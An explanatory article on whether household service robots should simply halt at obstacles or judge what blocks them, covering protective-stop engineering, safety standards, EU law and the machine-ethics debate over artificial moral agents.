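# Safe Stopping or Ethical Judgement in Household Service Robots

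## The question: halt at every obstacle, or judge what it is

A household service robot is a mobile robot that does tasks for people in a home, such as fetching, cleaning or delivering medicines. Homes are cluttered, and people and animals move about in them, so the robot will eventually find something in its way. The simplest response is to stop, but philosophers and engineers disagree about whether that is enough. The disagreement matters most when the person relying on the robot is old, frail and alone. The debate belongs partly to machine ethics, the study of how to give machines ethical reasoning, and partly to safety engineering, which has standards for when and how a machine must halt.

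### The hallway case

In an invented example, an 82-year-old woman lives alone, and every evening a robot carries her tablets from the kitchen down a narrow hallway to the living room. One evening something blocks the hallway, and the robot can't get round it. The obstacle is either (a) a laundry bag, (b) her cat, asleep, or (c) the woman herself, who has fallen and cannot get up.

Suppose the robot follows a single rule: if anything is in the path, halt, and move again once the path is clear. Engineers call such a halt a protective stop, an automatic halt triggered by a safety sensor or a fault, after which the robot can resume. The rule requires only a sensor that can detect whether something is in the path. In all three versions, the robot stops short of the obstacle and waits with the tablets, but the wait ends differently in each.

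If the robot halts at the laundry bag, it stays there until somebody moves the bag. The woman in her chair may eventually notice that her tablets have not come, walk down the hallway and pick the bag up, or she may doze off and miss the dose. For many tablets a late dose matters little, but a time-critical medicine can cause harm or lose its effect if she takes it outside a short window.

The cat wakes and wanders off, perhaps in ten minutes or perhaps in three hours, and the robot drives on without anyone's help. Halting again causes a delay, but it is plainly right here because the alternative is to push a machine into a sleeping animal.

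When the obstacle is the woman, the halt does what the sensor is meant to do and keeps the robot from running into an injured person. But she can't get up to clear the path, so the robot stands a metre away from her until its battery runs down or somebody happens to visit. She misses her medicine and, far worse, nobody knows that she is on the floor. This is harm through inaction. The robot did not cause the fall, and she would be lying there just the same in a house without a robot, but people disagree about whether that makes the halt acceptable.

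All sides in the dispute agree that the robot should not drive on. They disagree about what it should do in the minutes after it halts, and so about its fallback, which is what it does when it cannot continue as planned. The fallback could be to wait, slow down, go round, speak, or call a person.

A designer could improve the fallback without making the robot recognise anything. The robot could message the woman's daughter whenever something has blocked it for ten minutes. After a fall, that message could save the woman's life. But the daughter would get the same message for the bag and the cat, and she would start to ignore it after driving across town a few times for a sleeping cat. If the robot could recognise what was blocking it, it could send an urgent message only for a fall. Recognition is sometimes wrong, however, and a robot that mistakes a woman in a bathrobe for a heap of washing,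 and whose rules let it nudge washing aside, is more dangerous than one that stops for everything.

### What household robots do today

Robots that could encounter this hallway exist, though few people live with one. The Los Angeles Times' *Robot caregiver helps aging Americans stay in their homes* (2026) reports that, apart from robot vacuum cleaners, the closest thing many older adults have to a care robot is a smart speaker. It also describes an exception, a wheeled robot called Stretch 4, made by Hello Robot, which a University of New Hampshire laboratory is testing in an apartment in Durham, New Hampshire. Several times a day, the robot rolls out of a hallway and asks Brian Marquis, who is 59 and has dementia after a brain injury, whether he wants to exercise. If he says yes, its screen plays a workout video. It also reminds him to eat lunch and drink water.

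Some of its work resembles the tablet round. GOOD's *A dementia patient and his wife got their lives back* reports that it fetches water bottles from the fridge and reads out the small print on prescriptions. But 林承志 (2026), in the Taiwanese news report *機器人陪長輩，家人少做什麼？*, explains that the robot only gives medication reminders from a written care routine and does not decide whether Marquis takes a medicine, how much, or when to change it. Hello Robot lists the Stretch 4 at $29,950, but individuals cannot yet order one for help at home, where its use is limited to small trials with engineers and occupational therapists.

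Marquis's wife, Brenda, used to be afraid to leave him alone for long. Because of the robot, she now goes out to shop or play mahjong, for several hours at a time according to GOOD. This benefits her, but it also matters for the hallway case, because the robot is working when no other person is there to notice that it has stopped. 林承志 therefore advises families to settle in advance who will notice if a sensor misreads something or the connection drops.

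Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues (2025) describe the same trade-off in *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care*, a review of 248 publications. They observe that a robot may make an older person less dependent on other people but more dependent on the technology, which causes serious trouble when the robot malfunctions. They reviewed social robots, whose main purpose is interaction, and distinguished them from physically assistive robots that fetch, carry and lift, though the two groups overlap. The point also applies to assistive robots. If a woman has stopped going to the kitchen for her tablets because a robot brings them, she still depends on it on an evening when it halts.

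NEO, a humanoid robot from the company 1X, is closer to the popular idea of a household robot. 1X opened orders in October 2025 at $20,000 and planned the first American deliveries for 2026. SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real* recounts that when The Wall Street Journal spent a day with NEO that October, a person in a virtual-reality headset controlled everything it did. A later article, BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*, gives opening a door as an example of what NEO can do alone, and suggests that any task longer than about 30 seconds is probably too much for it.

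A person looking through the robot's cameras would recognise a fallen woman at once, but the human operator is not on call. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech report, says the owner must schedule a session and then grant the 1X employee access by voice or by phone. This works for laundry, but if a woman falls at nine in the evening with no session scheduled, no operator will be there to see her.

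### Moor's four kinds of ethical machine

A robot that halts for obstacles already behaves acceptably in some sense. The usual vocabulary for describing that sense comes from the philosopher James Moor. In a short 2009 essay, *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, he distinguished machines by how ethics enters into what they do.

An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not, which includes almost everything in a kitchen. Moor's example was a digital watch that helps its owner get to appointments on time. In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan give the example of a plain kettle that can burn your hand, and remark that "agent" is a strange word for something that does not act in any meaningful sense.

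An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations, usually about safety, built into its design, but it does not represent ethical principles. Moor's examples include cash machines that pay out the right amount and aircraft devices that warn pilots when the ground is near. Formosa and Ryan's household example is a kettle with a circuit-breaker that cuts the power when the kettle draws too much current. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), the roboticist Alan Winfield also classed as implicit a mobile robot that automatically stops when it detects a human walking in front of it. The robot that halts in the hallway is therefore a clear example of an implicit ethical agent.

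An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out what to do, including when principles conflict. Moor described such an agent as acting from ethics, not merely according to ethics. Formosa and Ryan discuss an example for the home, Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson's EthEl system. When a patient refuses a medicine, EthEl weighs the harm of the missed dose against the patient's right to refuse it.

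A full ethical agent makes ethical judgements, as an explicit agent does, but also has consciousness, intentionality (thoughts that are about something) and free will. In the hallway case, the daughter or a visiting nurse would be a full agent. Winfield held that no machine was one. He thought the step from impact agent to implicit agent was fairly small, the step from implicit to explicit much bigger, and the step from explicit to full huge.

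On Moor's definitions, a robot can judge what an obstacle is and still be an implicit agent rather than an explicit one. Suppose the hallway robot has a camera, software that can tell a bag from a cat from a person, and a short table of responses: for a bag, ask the woman to move it; for a cat, wait; for a person on the floor, phone for help. This robot is more discriminating than other implicit agents, but it represents no ethical principle, because its designer did the moral thinking beforehand and wrote down the results. Now suppose the woman is sitting on the hallway floor by choice, sorting photographs, and tells the robot to leave her alone. Concern for her safety conflicts with respect for her wishes, and the table has no row for that. A robot that could weigh the two would be an explicit agent.

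"Judge what it is" can mean classifying an object or working out what one ought to do about it, and a robot might do the first well without attempting the second. Formosa and Ryan admit that there may be marginal cases, and Winfield's own laboratory robot looks like one. It simulated the consequences of each possible next action and chose between them using hard-coded rules for minimising harm. Winfield counted it as an explicit agent, but a stricter reader of Moor could object that fixed rules about harm make it only an implicit one.

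Moor thought that settling for implicit agents meant being "content with too little". He also cautioned that being competent to make a decision does not give a robot the standing to make it, which matters particularly in homes. A robot might choose a person's next meal well, and she would still have good reason to prefer choosing it herself.

### Three positions, and where the dispute stands

Much of the argument uses a different term, the artificial moral agent. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) reserve it for robots that meet two conditions. The robot must reason morally about a situation "without the direct real time input from a human user", and this reasoning must aim at more than decisions about safety and security. NEO under remote control fails the first condition because a person does the reasoning, and the halting robot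 fails the second because its rule concerns only safety. Formosa and Ryan start from the same definition and apply the term only to Moor's explicit and full agents.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins hold that a safe robot can work in a morally serious setting without any moral reasoning of its own. Formosa and Ryan hold that some robots, though by no means all, need moral judgement because safety alone cannot settle every case they will meet. A third position would let the robot judge what to do next, but only within fixed limits and with a safety layer, a part of the control system that can halt or limit the robot whatever the rest of its software has decided.

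In *Artificial Moral Agents*, a 2025 survey from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, Reiter, Norman and colleagues examined ten papers from 2017 to 2024. They found that one, by Formosa and Ryan, openly favours developing artificial moral agents. Two clearly oppose it, one by the robot ethicist Amanda Sharkey and the other by van Wynsberghe and Robbins. The survey classed the other seven as neutral.

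Nobody should treat this count as a vote, because a single reviewer chose the papers, starting from three search phrases on Google Scholar and following citations, and gave priority to conceptual work over user studies and attempts to build such machines. The count shows that the committed camps in the philosophical literature are small, but not what happens when a robot meets an obstacle in somebody's home. Service robots appear only in a summary table, as a setting that van Wynsberghe and Robbins discuss.

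Definitions of an artificial moral agent also vary. Reiter and colleagues quote an earlier survey that defines one as "capable of engaging in moral behavior or at least of avoiding immoral behavior". A robot that stops short of a sleeping cat might already meet the second half of that definition, but it clearly does not meet van Wynsberghe and Robbins's. Two people could therefore want the same robot in the woman's hallway and still disagree about whether it should be an artificial moral agent.

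The survey concentrates on two arguments against artificial moral agents. One is that nobody can teach a machine correct ethics, in part because people do not agree on an ethical theory. Reiter and colleagues credit this point to van Wynsberghe and Robbins, who were reporting the philosopher Ryan Tonkens. The other argument is that nobody can say who is responsible for what the machine does. The survey also discusses two arguments in favour of such machines, that they are inevitable and that they would prevent harm.

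Their example of preventing harm comes from Cervantes and colleagues. An armed thief attacks an elderly person in a park, and the care robot beside her can either do nothing and let her be harmed, or disarm the thief and perhaps injure him. As in the hallway, someone suffers if the robot does nothing. The example is otherwise a poor guide to the hallway, because the robot in the park has to weigh one person's safety against another's, whereas a phone call for the fallen woman injures nobody. The hard part in the hallway is establishing that a call is needed.

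Reiter and colleagues set out four options for assigning responsibility: hold the developers liable, hold the owner liable, treat the damage as nobody's fault, or have the state pay from a tax on such machines. In a home where one person lives alone, the owner may well be the woman on the floor. It would be perverse to hold her responsible for the robot that stood beside her, so only the other three options remain.

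The survey cautiously suggests at the end that artificial moral agents may serve best as "assistive ethical tools" and not as fully autonomous agents. Such a tool needs a person to make the decision. When the laundry bag or the cat is in the way, the robot can ask the woman what to do. After a fall she may be unable to answer, so someone elsewhere has to decide, and the robot must at least be able to tell when to contact them.

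## How a protective stop works and what the standards require

A robot in a hallway must stop before it touches anything in front of it, even if its route-planning software has just crashed. Engineers therefore build the protective stop as a short chain of parts that works independently of the rest of the robot. *Robotics* (2024), a draft safety standard for service robots from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), has separate clauses for the stages of this process, including object sensing, stopping functions, braking and restart.

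### From the sensor to the restart

A protective stop often begins with a laser scanner, which sweeps a beam around the robot in a flat plane many times a second and times the light's return to measure the distance to the nearest surface in each direction. The designer marks out a protective field, an area ahead of the robot that must be empty while it moves, and any reading inside that field triggers a stop. The reading is only a distance, so a bag, a cat and a person all produce the same signal. The scanner can also miss an outstretched hand if its beam passes 20 centimetres above the floor. Designers can add a bumper that detects contact, a depth camera, or a downward-looking sensor that finds the edge of a stair. Faults also trigger a stop, such as a wheel turning faster than its motor should be driving it.

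The signal goes to a safety controller, a simple, separate computer that forms the core of the robot's safety layer and can block movement. In a typical design, two circuits process each signal independently, and the robot stops if their results differ. The navigation software can request movement but can't override a stop. Some newer designs connect the safety controller and the navigation software more closely. In Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*, Amit Goel of the chip designer Nvidia describes a system that interprets sensor data about possible hazards, stops the robot when conditions are unsafe and otherwise lets it keep working.

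The electrical safety standard IEC 60204-1 sorts stops into three categories. In a category 0 stop, the controller cuts power to the motors at once. The wheels then coast, unless the robot has spring-loaded brakes that clamp shut when they lose power. In a category 1 stop, the motors slow the robot, and the controller cuts their power once it is at rest. A category 2 stop works the same way but leaves the motors powered afterwards. Cutting power works even when the motor electronics have failed, but nothing then controls how the robot slows down. Braking under power is smoother and can keep the robot on its path, but it needs working motors. A designer can combine the two methods by having the safety controller monitor the braking and cut power if the robot isn't slowing as planned.

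The robot must stay still after it stops. If the motors still have power, the controller monitors the wheels and cuts the power if they turn. If the power is off, brakes or friction must hold the robot, which is easy on a level floor and harder on a ramp.

After a protective stop, the robot may restart by itself when the field is clear, or a restart interlock may hold it until somebody confirms that it can go. An automatic restart lets the hallway robot deliver the tablets after the cat has walked away. The risk is that the robot restarts while a hand is lying undetected below the beam. An interlock removes that risk, but somebody has to press a button every time the cat blocks the hallway.

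An emergency stop is different because a person starts it, usually by pressing a red button after seeing a danger that the robot has not detected. Under ISO 13850, the general standard for emergency stops, the button must work at all times and override every other function. The button also latches, so the robot stays still until someone releases it, and releasing it must not by itself restart the robot. The motors must end up without power, which rules out a category 2 stop. An emergency stop is a backup for the protective stop and can't replace it, because a woman lying on the hallway floor is unlikely to reach the button and a cat can't use it.

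A protective stop works only if the sensor, the controller and the brake all work. David Brandt, chief technology officer of the robot maker Universal Robots, points out in *Dynamische Roboter und funktionale Sicherheit* that the reliability of a system is the product of the reliabilities of its parts. Suppose each of the three parts works on 999 of every 1,000 occasions, and they fail independently. All three then work on about 997 of 1,000 occasions, so the system fails about three times as often as any one part. Engineers therefore like to keep the number of parts small.

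### How far away the robot must begin to stop

A robot needs time to react and then to brake, and a person may be walking towards it meanwhile. If the robot travels at speed v, reacts in time t and brakes at rate a, it covers v × t before braking and v² ÷ 2a while braking. It stops after t + v ÷ a seconds, during which a person approaching at speed w covers w × (t + v ÷ a). The total distance covered by the robot and the person is the gap at which the stop must begin.

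Take a robot moving at 0.6 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and a braking rate of 1 metre per second squared. It travels 0.18 metres while reacting and another 0.18 while braking, so 0.36 metres in 0.9 seconds. A person walking towards it at a brisk 1.6 metres per second covers 1.44 metres in that time. The stop must therefore begin when they are 1.8 metres apart. With the same reaction time and brakes, other speeds give these figures:

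| Robot's speed (m/s) | Time to stop (s) | Robot travels (m) | Person travels (m) | Stop must begin at (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.28 | 1.28 | 1.56 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 1.44 | 1.80 |
| 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.80 | 2.08 | 2.88 |

The numbers are illustrative, and a real calculation adds a margin for measurement error and for an arm that reaches ahead of the body. In these examples, most of the distance comes from the person's movement. Even a robot that is barely moving needs 0.48 metres, because the person keeps walking during the robot's reaction time. At 0.6 metres per second, doubling the braking rate shortens the gap from 1.8 to 1.23 metres, but harder braking can also spill whatever the robot is carrying or unbalance someone who is leaning on it.

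The row for 0.5 metres per second matches the advised top speed near people in China's first national standards for humanoid robots, which apply from 1 April 2027, according to *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (Beijing Daily, 2026).

In a narrow hallway, a protective field can't extend 1.8 metres in every direction, because the walls would be inside it and the robot would never move. The designer has to make the field a strip about as wide as the robot and 1.8 metres long. That works for somebody walking straight towards the robot from the far end, but not for somebody who steps out of a side door one metre ahead. At 0.6 metres per second, the robot would still be moving at about 0.44 metres per second when they met, if the person kept walking. At 0.2 metres per second, it would stop with 12 centimetres to spare. Travelling a six-metre hallway at the lower speed takes 30 seconds instead of 10, a delay too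 short to make a delivery of tablets dangerously late.

In the hallway case, the bag, the sleeping cat and the fallen woman all stay where they are, so 0.36 metres plus a margin would be enough. A robot that can't distinguish a still obstacle from an approaching one must treat every obstacle as approaching and halt 1.8 metres away. If it could measure whether obstacles were moving, it could come closer to still ones without knowing what they were.

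A robot also can't pass a person in a narrow hallway by keeping its distance. In a hallway 90 centimetres wide, a robot 50 centimetres wide leaves 40 centimetres for a person standing against the wall, so it must either wait or pass so close that they may touch. To let it pass, engineers have to make the contact itself harmless. In *サービス･介護分野で人と協働するロボットの安全評価* (2015), Ikeda Hiroyasu, a Japanese occupational safety researcher, sets out the methods that ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, allows near people. A designer can limit the robot's force and power, monitor speed and distance, or monitor that the robot stays at a standstill. An older rule of thumb limited the force to 150 newtons, roughly the weight of a 15-kilogram suitcase, but the edition of the standard current in 2015 had dropped it.

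A force limit for factory workers may not suit a frail woman of 82. When ISO published its standard for care robots in 2014, it warned that no exhaustive, internationally recognised data existed on pain or injury limits for impacts. Limiting speed is an easier way to protect her, because the energy of an impact rises with the square of speed. A 25-kilogram robot has 4.5 joules of kinetic energy at 0.6 metres per second and 0.5 joules at 0.2 metres per second.

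### What ISO 13482 covers

The care-robot standard, ISO 13482 (*Robots and robotic devices*, 2014), covers three types of personal care robot: mobile servant robots, which include most machines that fetch and carry; physical assistant robots, which help a person move; and person carriers. It excludes toys, industrial robots, military robots, flying and water-borne robots, and anything faster than 20 kilometres an hour.

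It also excludes robots that are medical devices, which may matter for a robot that brings medicine. A robot that only carries a box of tablets down a hallway probably still counts as a household robot. One marketed for selecting doses or managing a treatment may count as a medical device, which is subject to other rules.

The standard is mainly about harm to people, but its scope extends "where appropriate" to domestic animals and property, which it groups together as safety-related objects. A sleeping cat and a glass lamp both fall into this category. A manufacturer must consider the risk to both where relevant, but this wording does not require the robot to tell them apart. If the robot stops before touching anything, it protects the cat without having to recognise it as an animal.

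The 2014 edition covers emergency stops, limits on speed and force, and the difference between allowed and unintended contact. Care work requires this distinction because a robot can't help somebody out of a chair without touching them.

The revised draft has a separate clause on autonomous decisions, as it does for hazards such as noise, batteries and electrical interference. Under this clause, as under the others, the manufacturer should first look for an inherently safe design, then add safeguards, then tell the user about any remaining risks, and must verify the result. For example, if a robot may mistake a person for laundry, its manufacturer has to ask what the mistake could lead to. The manufacturer could remove the robot's ability to push laundry, limit the force of the push, or improve the recognition. A robot that meets the clause can still be an implicit ethical agent in Moor's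 sense.

The higher the risk, the more reliable the stop must be. The draft requires the manufacturer to estimate how severe an injury could be, how probable the hazardous event is, and whether the person could avoid it. These estimates determine the required performance level, which grades the reliability of a safety function from a to e. Level e, the highest, allows less than one dangerous failure in ten million hours of operation, or about 1,140 years. Brandt notes that some robots may need this level depending on where they work, and that reaching it requires duplicated parts, fault-tolerant design and certified components. A frail user raises the estimated risk, since a small collision could break her hip and she can't easily step aside.

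This grade measures only whether the robot stops when it should. A robot that halts a metre from the fallen woman and stands there all night has not failed by this measure. ISO 13482 addresses hazards associated with the use of the robot, which do not obviously include a fall that the robot did not cause. There is a stronger case for including a missed dose of a time-critical medicine, at least if the manufacturer sells the robot to deliver medicines, because the user then relies on it to bring them.

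### The revision

The 2014 edition is still the published standard. The revision reached the final-draft stage in July 2025, and in June 2026 ISO still listed it as under development, in the approval phase. A European catalogue entry gave its publication date as 22 March 2026 but marked it as not published.

*ISO/PWI 13482*, a notice from the British Standards Institution (BSI), gives the reasons for the change. When the first edition appeared, the market for service robots was young and few people had experience of them in real use. The requirements did not distinguish enough between types of robot or fully reflect which robot parts were on the market. The lack of parts is a serious problem for manufacturers, because a requirement for a highly reliable sensor is of little use if nobody sells one that fits a household machine. The committee therefore planned to draw on what manufacturers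 had learned in certifying their robots against the first edition.

The draft that ISO circulated for comment in 2024 is broader, covering commercial as well as personal service robots. It drops the clauses on person carriers and gives wearable robots, such as powered leg supports, their own chapter. It also adds clauses on cybersecurity, data privacy and robots that use lifts. Cybersecurity matters for a protective stop if an intruder could switch off the safety layer through the robot's network connection. ISO may have changed any of this in the final draft.

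The draft's new scope limits the standard mainly to the safety of persons and drops the phrase about domestic animals and property. The word "mainly" leaves room for both, so the omission does not mean manufacturers can ignore animals. The draft also excludes cleaning robots and lawnmowers that have their own standards, but it covers a robot with several uses if one of them falls within the scope. A robot that mops the floor and carries tablets would therefore be covered because it carries tablets.

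Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies published between 2021 and 2025 and found that the adaptation of key safety standards in research also lagged behind advances in the technology. Most of the studies concerned physical safety, and fewer dealt with standards, cybersecurity or social and ethical questions.

### When standing still is not a safe state

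A safe state is one in which the robot presents no unacceptable risk. A low robot on four wheels is usually safe when it is standing still with the power off. The standards already cover cases where being without power is unsafe. The 2024 draft lists power failure and shutdown among the general hazards, and has a further clause on loss of power in wearable robots.

A robot that balances is the clearest exception. A machine on two legs, or on two wheels side by side, stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its posture. The Chinese standards that Beijing Daily describes call for a humanoid to update its information about its own joints and posture at least 200 times a second. To slow down, a two-wheeled robot has to drive its wheels ahead of its body so that it leans back. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors, so a balancing robot can no longer correct its posture and falls.

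Some humanoids now weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms). Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore told Mint that a humanoid that loses power "can fall over and crush you". Brandt thinks a fall is already physically dangerous when the robot weighs more than 30 kilograms. His company makes industrial robot arms, so it has a commercial reason to emphasize the weaknesses of humanoids, but this does not change the physics of a fall.

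A balancing robot could stop correctly in the hallway and still injure the fallen woman. If a humanoid 1.6 metres tall stops one metre from her and waits for her to move, it is well outside its stopping distance but could fall on her when its battery runs out. Such a robot needs a fallback that gets it safely to the floor, for instance by stepping back and sitting down while it still has power.

Manufacturers are trying several remedies. The founder of Neura Robotics says its 176-pound two-legged robot first tries to recover its balance after a fault and, if it can't, collapses onto itself rather than toppling outwards. Dexmate avoids the problem by mounting its robots' arms on a wheeled base, with the battery and electronics low down. The wheeled design is easier to verify, but it doesn't work well on stairs.

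ISO is preparing a standard for balancing robots, ISO 25785-1, but it covers only industrial workplaces that the public cannot freely enter. It excludes household robots and refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482. The draft defines actively controlled stability as the need for active control to stay balanced, which means the robot could become unstable without power. ISO lists it as a committee draft, an earlier stage than the revision of ISO 13482 has reached. BSI says the new standard is needed because existing standards for industrial robots and driverless trucks do not address the hazards of balancing machines.

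ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* reports the timetable given by Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation, an American trade body. ISO approved the project in May 2025, and more than 120 experts from 17 countries aim to publish the standard around May 2028, a pace Franklin called fast. But 1X is already taking orders for NEO. Until ISO publishes something more specific, the manufacturer of a household humanoid has to rely on the general stability clauses in ISO 13482 and its own risk assessment. Japan has had a standard for one kind of balancing machine, JIS B 8446-3, since 2016, but it applies to robots that carry a rider.

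A robot can also stand steady and still be dangerous because of what it is holding. If it halts while pouring boiling water, the water keeps flowing until the robot tilts the kettle back. If a power cut makes its gripper go slack over someone's lap, the halt causes the burn. A designer can use a gripper that stays closed without power, or let the arm finish a short movement to a safe place before the motors switch off. Either choice has to suit the task, since a gripper shouldn't stay closed if it is holding somebody's wrist.

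A robot that supports a person poses a similar problem. If it is lifting a man from his bed to a chair and detects a fault halfway, cutting the power may drop him, and freezing leaves him hanging in a sling. The safe state is to have him in the bed or the chair, so the robot must be able to get him to one of them after the fault. That requires backup power, or a way for a carer to lower him by hand.

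Even a low, stable robot can be a hazard once it stops, because with its brakes locked it may block a narrow hallway that a paramedic needs to get through. ISO's 2024 draft includes a clause on moving a robot in an emergency, and a brake that a person can release from outside would be an obvious provision for a home.

### What EU law requires

Standards are voluntary, but European law gives manufacturers a strong reason to follow them. The Machinery Directive sets essential safety requirements in general terms. If a robot complies with a standard cited under that directive in the EU's Official Journal, it is presumed to conform to the legal requirements that the standard covers. A manufacturer that doesn't follow the standard must show by other means that the robot is safe.

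The Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. ISO and its European counterpart are revising ISO 13482 to take account of both laws. Under the regulation, the control system of a machine designed to operate with some autonomy must not make it act beyond its defined task and movement space. A manufacturer that wants its robot to phone for help after a fall would be wise to include the call in the defined task from the start. An independent body must also assess safety functions that rely on self-evolving, machine-learning behaviour. A fixed laser scanner with a distance threshold does not need this assessment, which gives manufacturers a legal incentive to keep the protective stop simple. Many ordinary household appliances are covered by electrical safety law instead of the machinery rules, so a robot vacuum cleaner may be regulated differently from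 a robot that carries tablets.

The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, suitable data, human oversight and accuracy. Software can be high-risk when it is a safety component of a product that needs independent assessment under EU product law. Under an amendment that took effect in July 2026, the duties for AI built into such products start on 2 August 2028. A robot manufacturer will have to check which duties apply to it directly and which apply through the machinery rules. A program that uses no learned model and simply stops the robot at a fixed distance may not count as AI under the Act.

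If a robot placed on the market after 9 December 2026 injures someone, the new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies. It treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for damage from a defect without proof of negligence. The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but courts will presume a defect if she shows that the robot did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the harm she suffered. This is close to one of the four options Reiter and colleagues set out, which is to hold developers liable.

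A robot that runs into a woman is a straightforward case under this directive, but it is much less clear whether a robot that correctly stops beside her and calls nobody is defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect, and a court would consider how the manufacturer presented the robot and what use it could foresee. A buyer could hardly expect a robot sold for carrying laundry to notice a fall, but a court might expect a robot advertised as a companion for frail people living alone to do more than stop.

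## The case that safe machines are enough

The safety standards specify how a robot must stop but leave open most of what it should do next. Some writers think a safe robot needs to do nothing more, or at least nothing that requires moral judgement.

### The argument for halting

The simplest version of this view is an argument in four steps. None of the philosophers discussed below presents it in this form, and most would accept only part of it.

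1. The robot can come to rest without hurting anyone.
2. A robot at rest does no harm that counts against it.
3. The right response is the same whatever is in the way.
4. So the robot need only detect an obstacle. It need not know what the obstacle is.

The third step is necessary because the first two show only that halting is acceptable. Pushing a laundry bag gently aside might still be better than waiting behind it, but a robot that pushed bags and not cats would have to tell them apart. Anyone who wants a robot that detects obstacles without identifying them must therefore argue that halting is the best response to every obstacle.

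The second step depends largely on the words "that counts against it". The woman on the hallway floor clearly comes to harm while the robot stands beside her, but a defender of halting can answer that the robot did not cause the harm, or that preventing it was never the robot's job. Both answers are defensible, since people don't blame a washing machine for failing to notice that its owner has collapsed.

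The argument is also more convincing for the protective stop, in the first second, than for the fallback over the next hour. Someone could accept all of it for the stop and still reject it for the fallback.

The claim that the robot can stop safely is true of a low, four-wheeled machine but not of a humanoid that falls over when it loses power. The other two claims depend partly on facts about falls, medicines and cameras, but philosophers have also argued about them in general terms, mostly by comparing robots with other machines.

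### Lift doors and lawnmowers

The roboticist Matthias Scheutz has argued that the only way to minimise harm to people is to build morally competent robots. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that machine ethicists are the first to propose moral reasoning as the solution to a safety problem. They argue that lawnmowers, automatic doors, curling irons and blenders can all injure people, and that the solution has always been to add a safety feature or limit where people use the machine. A lift door has a sensor that keeps it from closing on anyone, and a mower has a guard around its blades. People use barbecues outdoors and keep chainsaws out of daycare centres.

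The protective stop is clearly the same kind of safety feature as the lift door and the mower guard. The comparison with lifts also helps with a difficulty that van Wynsberghe and Robbins do not discuss, which is that stopping can itself do harm. A lift can stick between floors with people inside. Lift makers dealt with this by fitting an alarm button and a line to someone who can send help, which did not require lifts to make moral judgements. So a defender of safe machines can accept that stopping sometimes does harm and still deny that a machine needs moral judgement. However, the alarm depends on a passenger pressing the button, and a woman who has just broken her hip may not be able to press one.

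Van Wynsberghe and Robbins themselves describe a machine that does harm by refusing to move. A couple have been drinking at home, the man becomes violent, and the woman runs to her car, which won't start because its breathalyser has detected alcohol. They use the case to show how hard it is to decide in advance what counts as misuse of a machine, and so to cast doubt on robots that would refuse immoral requests. But the case also counts against the claim that a machine at rest does no harm. Formosa and Ryan reply that an ordinary lock cannot take the woman's danger into account, whereas a machine with some moral judgement might. An override that starts the car and records its use would be a simpler remedy.

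A related argument came out of a laboratory experiment in which Alan Winfield and his colleagues programmed a small robot to keep other robots, which stood in for people, from entering a "hole". *Can we program or train robots to be good?* (Sharkey 2017) reports that when two of them headed for the hole at once, the rescuer had no way to rank them and sometimes dithered between them. Keith Miller, Marty Wolf and Frances Grodzinsky, quoted by Formosa and Ryan, commented that making this robot more capable would solve the problem, but making it "more ethical" would not. A faster robot, for example, might have reached both.

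Formosa and Ryan call this a false dichotomy. They want robots to be safe and capable too, and they note that a capable robot is better able to do what it judges it ought to do. But a robot triage nurse with more patients than medicine must still choose whom to treat first, however capable it is. They also think safety alone falls short when a robot could cause harm by failing to act.

In the hallway, greater capability would help a lot. Only one woman needs help, and helping her would not disadvantage anyone else. A robot with an arm could move the bag, one with a loudspeaker could ask the woman whether she is all right, and one with a better camera could tell her from a heap of washing. None of this requires the robot to weigh one person's safety against another's. But the point Miller and his colleagues make is awkward for anyone who wants a robot that only halts, because it supports building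 a more capable robot rather than a simpler one. A robot with all these abilities would have no reason to treat the bag and the woman alike.

Sison and Redín (2021) defend the safe-machine side in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*. Formosa and Ryan had observed that a merely safe robot may avoid pushing you into a river but won't try to save you if you fall in. Sison and Redín answer that safety rules can keep people from standing between the robot and the river, and that someone could build a separate rescue robot.

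The safety rule doesn't help a person who is already in the water or on the floor. The separate rescue machine is a better answer, and a modest version of it, the fall alarm, is already common. If the woman wears a pendant that reliably calls for help when she falls, it matters much less that the tablet robot does nothing. Something in the household still has to distinguish a fall from a dropped laundry bag, but it doesn't have to be the robot.

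### Being in a moral situation and having a moral role

Scheutz also holds that almost any everyday decision can become a moral one, because whatever the machine does or fails to do might harm someone. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask what he means by harm. If he means physical injury, then industrial robots need moral reasoning, since some have killed workers. If he includes the misuse of personal data, which has led to blackmail, stalking and refused mortgages, then every connected device in a home needs it too, including the television, fridge, alarm clock and kettle. They consider that conclusion untenable.

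Formosa and Ryan agree that some machines that could harm people, such as toasters, don't need moral judgement. They object only to the conclusion that no machine needs it. That objection is fair, but they still need a criterion for distinguishing robots from toasters.

*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) collects replies to van Wynsberghe and Robbins from eight machine ethicists and commentators. One of them, the philosopher Fabio Fossa, suggests starting from the task. If a task requires moral agency when a person does it, then giving it to a machine that works unsupervised also gives the machine a moral role. The question doesn't arise for tasks that require no moral agency, such as boiling water.

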